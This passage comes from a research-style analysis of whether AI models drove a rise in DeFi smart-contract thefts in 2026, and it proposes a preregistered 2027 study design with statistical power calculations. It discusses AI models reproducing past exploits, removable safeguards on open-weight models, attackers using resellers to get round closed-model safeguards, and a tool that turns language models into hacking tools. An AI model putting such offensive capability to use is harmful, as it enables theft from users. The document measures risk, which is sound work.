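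The effect of copying on a theft count is

thefts = original exploits × (1 + average copies per original).

If there are 60 original exploits a year and the average number of copies per original rises from 0.5 to two, thefts double from 90 to 180 without anyone finding more flaws. A single widely copied piece of code could cause such a rise.

But AI can also help attackers copy. If a model adapts a published exploit to a slightly different contract that the attacker couldn't have robbed alone, the extra theft is uplift. Removing all copies from the data would remove some of the effect researchers want to measure. Counting originals and copies separately is better. Copying can't explain growth in originals, while growth in copies could come from AI, more cloned contracts, or security firms publishing more detailed accounts of attacks.

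### Automation without language models

Attackers had speed and scale before language models could write exploits, though security researchers often treat both as signs of AI. Transactions usually wait in a public queue before they enter a block. An earlier survey from 2021, also called *SoK*, describes bots that read every waiting transaction, copied any that would make money and got their own version processed first. The bots could take funds that a white hat was trying to rescue.

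*The Blockchain Imitation Game* (2023) describes APE, a tool that copies a waiting transaction and the contracts behind it without determining what they are for. APE could have gotten ahead of 35 known DeFi attacks in real time and captured $73.74 million in profit from them.

*BACKRUNNER* (2024) tested a similar idea as a defense, on 54 past attacks. A defender can copy the exploit and move the money to safety after the attacker deploys a contract but before the theft. *BACKRUNNER* produced a working copy for 38 of the 54 attacks. Direct copying was enough for 14, and fixed rewriting rules produced another eight. Most or all of the other 16 apparently needed fuzzing, or automatically trying many inputs until one works. If it had instead acted after the first theft, the tool could have saved $296 million, or 91.1% of the assets at risk from later attacks.

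These tools mostly reuse an exploit that a person has already designed, so they can't replace a model that can find a new flaw. Ordinary scripts can do part of the searching, though. DL News reported that Gabi Urrutia suspected AI in the Truebit theft partly because the contract had been compiled with an old version of the compiler, but a script can often find contracts by compiler version. AI would be more useful for the next step, working out which of those contracts have exploitable errors.

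Older automation complicates judgments about single thefts more than comparisons between years. The same tools were available in 2025 and 2026, so they could explain the increase only if attackers had started using them much more or had greatly improved them. There is no obvious reason for either to have happened in 2026. Researchers could check by running scanners and fuzzers from before 2023 on the contracts that attackers robbed in 2026. If the old tools find most of the flaws, AI was probably not essential to finding them.

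### Audits and security budgets

If projects spent less on security, thefts could rise with no change in attackers. The market downturn makes such cuts plausible, because many projects hold much of their money in cryptocurrency. Moonwell's cbETH figures imply an ether price of about $1,960 in mid-February 2026, less than half the price at the end of September 2025.

Beyer's study is the largest source on audits, which are paid reviews of a project's code by outside experts. It covers 23,818 public audit findings from 22 firms, along with 218 thefts, from January 2022 to 27 March 2026. The five most common kinds of finding stayed the same throughout, though their order changed, and between 79% and 84% of each year's findings concerned Ethereum-style contracts. Beyer says the share of critical and high-severity findings stayed between 15% and 17% in every complete year, but the study's figure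 for 2022 is 22.7%. The share then fell slightly, from 16.8% in 2023 to 15.0% in 2025.

This stability is modest evidence against a large increase in badly flawed AI-written code, at least up to 2025. If new code had become much more dangerous, auditors would probably have found a larger share of serious errors. The share jumped to 22.2% in early 2026, but Beyer attributes part of this to firms publishing minor findings later than serious ones. The data also exclude code that nobody pays to audit, which may be where developers rely most on AI.

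Published findings fell 12% in 2025, from 7,412 to 6,504, which Beyer considers consistent with a "softer audit market." But most of 2025 came before the downturn, and the number seems to have recovered afterward. The 1,755 findings from the first 86 days of 2026 amount to about 7,400 a year, close to the 2024 level. Beyer calls this the 2023 pace, but the study's totals imply only about 5,600 findings in 2023.

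So the audit data don't show that the downturn cut security spending, but they don't rule it out either. Audit firms publish reports some time after projects pay for them, and auditors who use AI may report more findings for the same fee. The study also ends just before thefts jumped from 51 in the first quarter of 2026 to about 120 in the second, according to PeckShield counts cited by zkSecurity. Cuts to audit budgets would probably raise thefts more gradually than that. Invoices from audit firms, or the security budgets that some projects approve in public votes, would be better evidence of spending than published findings.

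*The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026) examines whether victims had been audited. Of 135 incidents in the first half of 2026, 68 hit projects with a public audit from before the attack. Another 35 hit projects with no identifiable audit, and the evidence for the other 32 was incomplete. Even if all 67 of those incidents hit unaudited projects and audits would have prevented them, half of the incidents would remain.

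An audited project can still be attacked through a part that no one reviewed. In 46 of the 68 audited cases, the attack went through something outside the scope of every known audit, such as a signing key or a script on a website. Another 20 went through reviewed code, and two were unclear. A project that saves money by auditing less of its system would still count as audited, so the number of unaudited victims could understate the harm from budget cuts.

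For the 20 attacks on reviewed code, the most relevant audit was typically 18 months old. zkSecurity considers most three-year-old audits "almost worthless", because attackers' methods improve even if the code stays the same. That may be right, but zkSecurity and ack3, the company behind the incident dataset, both sell security reviews. Gattermayer and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show how well audits work, because the dataset includes no projects that escaped attack. If those projects' audits were also typically 18 months old, the age of the audits would not explain the thefts.

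### The direction of each effect

The table also includes four explanations that come from the theft data themselves: more complete lists, lower prices, a larger stock of old contracts and the activity of state-backed groups.

| Explanation | Effect on apparent AI uplift | Data that would reveal it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders use AI | Hides it | Distinct confirmed flaws by submission date, and fixes | Successful bounty researchers nearly doubled; number of thefts prevented unknown |
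| Developers deploy faulty AI-written code | Inflates it | Who or what wrote the flawed code, in robbed and unharmed contracts | Moonwell is the best-known case, but Claude's role in the error is unclear |
| Attackers copy published exploits | Inflates it, except where AI made the copying possible | Separate counts of originals and copies | Common before capable AI agents; no yearly series |
| Attackers use older automation | Inflates it if its use grew | Results of running old tools on new victims | Capable tools existed by 2024; no sign of a sudden spread in 2026 |
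| Projects spend less on security | Inflates it | Audit invoices and approved budgets | Published findings dipped in 2025 and recovered in early 2026 |
| Databases list more small thefts | Inflates it | A search of the blockchain for unlisted thefts from 2025 | Probably explains part of the rise, but not all |
| Cryptocurrency prices fall | Hides it in raw counts, inflates it in rates per dollar of TVL | Monthly number of funded contracts | Ether and dollar TVL both fell |
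| More old contracts hold money | Inflates it | Number of funded contracts by age | Very unlikely to explain the whole rise in exploits of old code |
| State-backed groups steal more | Inflates it in dollar losses, with little effect on counts | The same totals without those groups' thefts | North Korea took about 85% of the money stolen in 2026 up to 30 October |

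## Designing a test that separates AI from other causes

Reanalyzing the data from 2025 and 2026 probably won't settle how much AI added to thefts, because there are so many rival explanations. The jump in incidents in the second quarter of 2026 is already known, so anyone can find an AI release shortly before it and call that the cause. A fairer test would be to fix a complete plan now and apply it to thefts that haven't happened yet.

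### A study plan for 2027

The test measures whether attackers exploit code flaws more often once anyone can download an AI model that is good at hacking. The outcome is the monthly rate x(m) / n(m), where x(m) is the number of code-flaw exploits in month m and n(m) is the number of funded contracts (those with at least $10,000). A researcher would post these choices in a public registry before 1 January 2027.

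| Part of the plan | Choice |
|---|---|
| Exposure date | November 2026, when Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Period before | May to October 2026 |
| Months left out | November and December 2026, while attackers start using the model |
| Period after | January to December 2027 |
| What counts | The first exploit of each funded contract, dated by block, with copied exploits marked |
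| Age of the data | Each month as the database shows it 90 days after the month ends |
| Formal test | Once, on 31 March 2028 |

There may be no copy of the database's mid-2026 figures saved the right length of time after those months. Using a later copy would raise the count for that period and make uplift harder to find, which is a safer error than exaggerating it.

The plan must also specify which database the researcher will use. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) reports both Immunefi's count of 207 incidents for the half-year and a count of 87 DeFi hacks from Quill Audits, a security firm. A researcher who could choose between them after seeing the results would have two chances to find an effect.

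The analysis starts by dividing the exploit rate after the exposure date by the rate before it. Immunefi's figures imply about 17 code-flaw exploits a month in 2026. If that rate and the number of funded contracts don't change, and clustering triples the variance, the 95% interval for the ratio will run from about 0.66 to 1.51. The study could rule out a doubling in that case, but not a 25% rise. An interval wholly below 2 would count against strong uplift from freely available models.

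If the rate rises, the three designs below test whether the rise has the pattern that AI would produce.

A flat rate would not rule out that AI helps attackers. Attackers already had AI models in mid-2026, so the study measures only what the newer models added. Defenders' use of AI could also hide its help to attackers, so the researcher should track confirmed bounty findings over the same months.

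### When attackers got access to capable models

The choice of November 2026 is debatable, because models that can write exploits reached different people at different times.

| Date | What became available | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found two new flaws in the October 2025 scan | The public, with safeguards |
| Late November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, which reproduced 13 of 20 recent thefts | The public, with safeguards |
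| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The public, with safeguards |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, which reproduced all 12 thefts in its test | Selected defenders |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, with open weights due by 27 July | Anyone with the hardware |
| August 2026 | Artex, a program that turns a language model into a hacking tool | Anyone |
| November 2026 | The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone with the hardware |

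A model has open weights if its developer publishes the numbers that make it work, so that others can run and modify it on their own machines. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that users can remove such a model's safeguards and that nobody can recall it. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with AISI's US counterpart, CAISI, placed Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, significantly below the newest closed models.

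That makes November 2026 a reasonable date for unrestricted access to strong hacking ability. It also fits Cheng and colleagues' forecast in May that models like Mythos Preview would be widely available in six to 12 months. But success on a simulated network may not carry over to smart contracts, so someone should test Kimi K3.1 Pro on recent contract thefts before the study begins. If it does badly, November is the wrong exposure date.

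Open models usually trail closed ones by about half a year. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a similar gap using an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. An attacker who waits for open weights therefore gets a given ability months after one who can get around a closed model's safeguards.

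*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found some attackers using cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to closed ones, so they don't have to wait for official access. Safeguards also change after release. Anthropic has begun blocking suspicious hacking requests more aggressively, while a verification program lets defenders through. The same model can therefore become less useful to a thief without a new release to mark the date.

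People also have to learn to use the AI they can get, so the release of a tool can matter as much as the release of a model. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that Artex's Chinese developer put it on the code-sharing site GitHub in August and later removed it, but copies and a commercial version still circulate. The FBI says the tool lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. For network break-ins, August 2026 may therefore be a better exposure date than any model release.

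The right date also depends on the target. Claude Opus 4.5 could already exploit many smart contracts in late 2025, but Cheng and colleagues found that browsers were much harder. They tested models on 41 patched flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. Mythos Preview used 21 of them to gain full control of the engine, and no other model did so even once with the standard tools. If AI caused the increases, smart contract thefts should have risen earlier than attacks on well-defended software.

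### A break in the trend

The simplest design looks for a sudden change after the exposure date. With μ(m) as the expected number of exploits in month m, the model is

log μ(m) = log n(m) + a + b × m + c × P(m) + d × P(m) × (m − m₀).

P is 0 before the exposure date m₀ and 1 after it. Before m₀, the rate grows by a factor of exp(b) each month. At m₀ it jumps by a factor of exp(c), so a c of 0.41 means a jump of about 50%. After m₀ it grows faster than before if d is positive.

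The design assumes that the old trend would have continued without the new model. That is hard to believe for smart contracts, because the total value locked in DeFi can fall by almost a third in six weeks, and one widely copied flaw can lead to a dozen thefts. AI releases are also so frequent that any month since September 2025 is within about two months of a date in the table above. Even if the trend really changed, an analyst could not tell from the change alone which release caused it, or whether any did.

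If attackers adopt a model gradually over nine months, thefts also rise gradually instead of jumping, which looks like the old trend speeding up.

Early access for defenders can even turn the expected rise in thefts into a fall. Suppose DeFi developers get a strong model in April and use it to repair their contracts, while attackers get an equally good one in November. Exploits may fall from April, and in November attackers will find fewer flaws left to exploit. Something like this may have happened in ordinary software. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but attacks had not yet shown a comparable rise.

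### Comparing affected and less affected contracts

A comparison group can deal with causes that affect everyone. The method, called difference-in-differences, measures how much more the rate grew in a group that AI should affect strongly than in one that it should affect less:

log μ(g, m) = log n(g, m) + a(g) + t(m) + δ × V(g) × P(m).

The term a(g) gives each group its own usual rate, and t(m) accounts for anything that changes both groups' rates by the same factor in a given month. V is 1 for the strongly affected group and 0 for the other, so exp(δ) is the extra growth in the strongly affected group's rate.

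Key compromises are a poor comparison group, and Artex has made them a worse one because it helps people break into the kind of company network where keys are kept. It may be better to compare code-flaw exploits of verified contracts, whose source code is public, with those of unverified contracts.

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input*, tested three AI agents on 387 contracts with known flaws. They kept the source code public but spread each contract over several blockchain addresses, so that an agent had to work out which code was running. The share of flaws that the agents correctly explained fell from 23.5% to 6.6%. This defense worked at least as well as publishing no source code, which suggests that hiding the code also hinders agents, though perhaps less.

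Chainalysis, however, believes AI has made hidden code much easier to attack. If so, the comparison would underestimate how much AI helps attackers, as would a comparison with key compromises. A researcher can test this in advance by giving a model the same contracts with and without source code and recording how often its attacks succeed in each case.

Here is the calculation with invented figures for six months on each side.

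| Group | Contract-months before | Exploits before | Contract-months after | Exploits after | Growth in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 120,000 | 60 | 100,000 | 110 | 2.2 times |
| Unverified | 60,000 | 24 | 50,000 | 28 | 1.4 times |

The exploit rate for verified contracts rose from 0.50 to 1.10 per 1,000 contract-months, a factor of 2.2. The rate for unverified contracts rose from 0.40 to 0.56, a factor of 1.4. Dividing the first factor by the second gives 1.57, so the best estimate is that AI raised exploits of verified contracts by 57%.

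That estimate is very uncertain. If incidents are independent, its 95% interval is

1.57 × exp(±1.96 × √(1/60 + 1/110 + 1/24 + 1/28)),

or about 0.84 to 2.9. The growth for verified contracts alone has a much narrower interval, from 1.6 to 3.0. About three-quarters of the variance in the comparison comes from the small unverified group. Removing the effect of outside causes has cost so much precision that a rise of 120% no longer gives a clear result.

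The design also assumes that the two rates would have grown by the same factor without AI. Plotting both rates for the months before the exposure date gives a partial check, because if they were already diverging, they would probably have kept diverging without AI. Attackers may also switch between groups. If AI makes verified contracts so profitable that thieves stop attacking unverified ones, the rate for unverified contracts falls and the estimate is too high.

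Developers, too, may respond by hiding their source code or scattering it as Huang, Ji and colleagues propose. The researcher should therefore assign each contract to a group by its status on 31 October 2026 and keep it in that group even if its status changes. Contracts deployed after that date need a separate analysis.

### Matching thefts to a capability index

Instead of a single date, the third design uses a running measure of what AI can do. If AI causes thefts, more capability should mean more thefts, just as a larger dose of a drug should have a larger effect:

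log μ(m) = log n(m) + a + b × m + β × C(m − L).

C is the capability index and L is the number of months attackers need to adopt a new model. One candidate for C is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. If C counts doublings of the time horizon, each doubling multiplies thefts by exp(β).

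METR's tasks are mostly ordinary software work, so a hacking index would be more relevant. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Only three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. SCONE-bench is more relevant still, but a few valuable contracts dominate its dollar scores.

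The estimated increase in thefts per doubling of AI capability depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. Recorded incidents rose 2.8-fold in a year. If capability doubled every 4.7 months, it doubled about 2.6 times in that year, and each doubling would correspond to 50% more thefts. If it doubled every eight months, it doubled 1.5 times, and each doubling would correspond to almost 100% more.

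Both calculations also attribute the entire rise to AI. If the index climbs steadily, β × C has the same shape as b × m, and the data can't be used to separate AI from anything else that grew steadily, such as the number of old contracts or the coverage of theft databases. Even a very good fit would then be little evidence that AI caused the rise. Changing L doesn't help, because moving a straight line sideways only changes the constant a.

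The design is useful when AI capability rises unevenly. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose well above the earlier trend in spring 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was a large step up for open models. If thefts stay level between such steps and climb a few months after each one, a confounder that changes steadily can't explain the pattern. The capability index should track the best model attackers can use, so it needs separate series for closed and open models.

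Direct measures of adoption would be better still. Todd mentions in *FBI ARTEX Alert* that researchers counted more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed to the public internet. A similar monthly count for smart contract tools would reflect attackers' actual use of AI much more closely than any test score. It would miss careful attackers who hide their panels, but it could still show when use rose sharply.

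### How many months of data the test needs

Suppose the rate before the exposure date is λ incidents a month and the researcher wants to detect growth by a factor of R. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the number of months needed on each side is about

T = 7.85 × φ × (1/λ + 1/(R × λ)) / (ln R)².

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detecting an effect. φ is the ratio of variance to mean, which is 1 for independent incidents. The table uses 12 incidents a month, the rate for all types of theft in 2025.

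| Rise to detect | Independent incidents | Three times the variance | Three times the variance, allowing for a trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 months each side | 6 | 25 |
| 50% | 7 | 20 | 80 |
| 25% | 24 | 71 | 284 |

For a doubling of independent incidents, the sum is 7.85 × (1/12 + 1/24) / 0.48, or just over two months.

The last column applies to the break-in-trend design. Estimating a slope as well as a jump takes roughly four times as much data, because the two look alike over a short period if the slope is steep. Detecting a 25% jump would take almost 24 years of data on each side of the break, which is too long for the answer to be of much use.

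The number of months needed to detect a given rise is inversely proportional to the incident rate. At the 2026 rate of about 17 code-flaw exploits a month, detecting a doubling takes a little over four months of data on each side, assuming tripled variance and no trend. The 2027 plan uses six months before and twelve after, which gives it an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 70%.

Comparing groups takes longer than detecting an overall rise in thefts. In the invented example, verified contracts are exploited 10 times a month and unverified ones four times. At those rates, detecting a doubling only in exploits of verified contracts needs about 11 months of data on each side, or 32 with tripled variance. The true figure is probably lower than 32, since the comparison cancels any burst of thefts that hits both groups in proportion. A year of data might therefore show convincingly that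 thefts rose without establishing the cause.

The quickest remedy is to count more incidents instead of waiting longer. If an automated search of the ledger tripled the monthly count without adding more clusters of related thefts, the study would take a third as long.

### Errors that produce false results

Choosing the break date after seeing the data is the most tempting error. Thefts jumped in the second quarter of 2026, around the time of Mythos Preview, and a researcher who tests that date now will find a highly significant break. The same data suggested the date, so the significance means very little. (Mythos Preview is also an odd suspect, given that it went to selected defenders.)

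Testing many dates also raises the chance of a false alarm. The access table has seven dates. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Tests of neighboring dates share data, so the actual chance is somewhat lower, but still far above 5%.

Ignoring clustering is nearly as harmful in a single test. If clustering makes the variance three times what the test assumes, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one about 26% of the time.

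Late entries can create false growth or hide real growth, so the plan compares each month's total at the same length of time after the month ended. CertiK's revisions alone have been as large as the smallest effect in the power table.

Running the test on dates when nothing relevant happened can catch several of these errors. With 24 such dates from 2023 and 2024, about one should be significant by chance. If five are, the intervals are too narrow. The researcher should also repeat the main test without the largest group of related exploits, with a second database, and on one blockchain at a time. A finding that disappears when one blockchain is left out probably has a local cause.

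### Other cyber records in autumn 2026

If AI made attackers more effective in general, other records of cybercrime should have changed too. They did, but mostly about half a year after the jump in crypto thefts.

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The NCSC has direct reports from victims and credits the new tools with "an uplift in capability". But it gives no count, and a rise in AI-assisted attacks isn't necessarily a rise in total attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both reports can be true, because the NCSC says attackers are using familiar weaknesses, not new ones.

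Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, counts reports of personal data leaks through unauthorized access. Its table *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) lists 166 reports in April, 235 in August, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily rate rose fivefold from September to October. Reports were already rising before then, since Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 1,256 for the whole previous fiscal year, or about 105 a month.

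These figures are counts of reports, not of separate attacks. The regulator notes that the figures are provisional and that a company and its contractor may both report the same event. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a 13 November attack on KARTE, a service run by Plaid, that led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each company filed a report, the attack would add more reports than the regulator received from April to mid-October.

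A shared weakness could have a similar effect. *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026) lists a decade-old flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, in October's wave of incidents. Many victims of one flaw are not independent evidence that attackers have improved, although AI may have helped attackers reach them all so quickly.

The evidence that AI was involved in Japan is real but limited. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says that AI tools powered many of the attacks. eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) reports that investigators found Artex on servers used to attack Japanese companies, and identified eight companies that had disclosed breaches. Those eight make up about 1% of the reports from early October. Others may well have had the same cause, but nobody has published a count.

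The timing does not fit one common cause very well. DefiLlama's count of crypto incidents jumped in April to June, while Japan's reports were rising slowly. Crypto incidents then stayed near their 2026 average in October, when Japan's reports multiplied. AI could still explain both increases if attackers learned to exploit smart contracts first and got good tools for network break-ins only in August. That explanation is plausible given what models could do at each date, but it was proposed after the data were known. The autumn records support the general claim that AI helps attackers, but they are little help in explaining why crypto thefts rose in the spring.

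### Predictions for 2027

The table shows what to expect if the newest freely available models at least double the rate of code-flaw exploits (strong uplift), raise it by about a quarter (weak uplift) or leave it unchanged. The exact thresholds are judgment calls.

| Measure | Check on | Strong uplift | Weak uplift | No uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-flaw exploits a month, January to June 2027, adjusted to the 2026 number of funded contracts | 30 September 2027 | 34 or more | About 21 | About 17 |
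| Rate in the second half of 2027 divided by the rate in the first half | 31 March 2028 | At least 1.5 | About 1.1 | About 1 |
| Growth for verified contracts divided by growth for unverified ones, 2027 against May to October 2026 | 31 March 2028 | At least 1.5 | About 1.15 | About 1 |
| Share of incidents with a known loss that took less than $100,000, all of 2027 | 31 March 2028 | Over 40% | 30% to 35% | About 29% |
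| Separate attacks behind Japan's breach reports, April to June 2027 | 30 September 2027 | Over 1,000 | About 650 | About 500 |

The second row depends on the lag between closed and open models. If the lag stays at four to seven months, open models should match the closed models of December 2026 between April and July 2027. Strong uplift should then produce another rise in the second half of 2027. The third row assumes that models still read source code better than compiled programs. The 29% share in the fourth row comes from DefiLlama's entries for November 2026. Because that sample is small, the researcher should replace the 29% with a full year's figure.

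The last row covers ordinary hacking. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, has warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in such incidents in the coming months. There were 514 reports from April to June 2026. Some probably described the same attack, so the 500 in the table slightly favors the no-uplift case.

By September 2027 the first row should distinguish strong uplift from none. With tripled variance and no uplift, the monthly average for those six months would fall between about 11 and 23 in 95% of cases, so an average of 34 would be very surprising. An average of 21 would fit either weak uplift or none.

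The combination of results matters more than any single result. If exploits double but verified and unverified contracts are hit equally, the share of small thefts stays at 29%, and one copied flaw accounts for most of the increase, AI is probably not the main cause. If exploits double across unrelated contracts, verified and small contracts are hit hardest, and exploits rise again after the next strong open model is released, it would be hard to name another cause that would produce all of these results.
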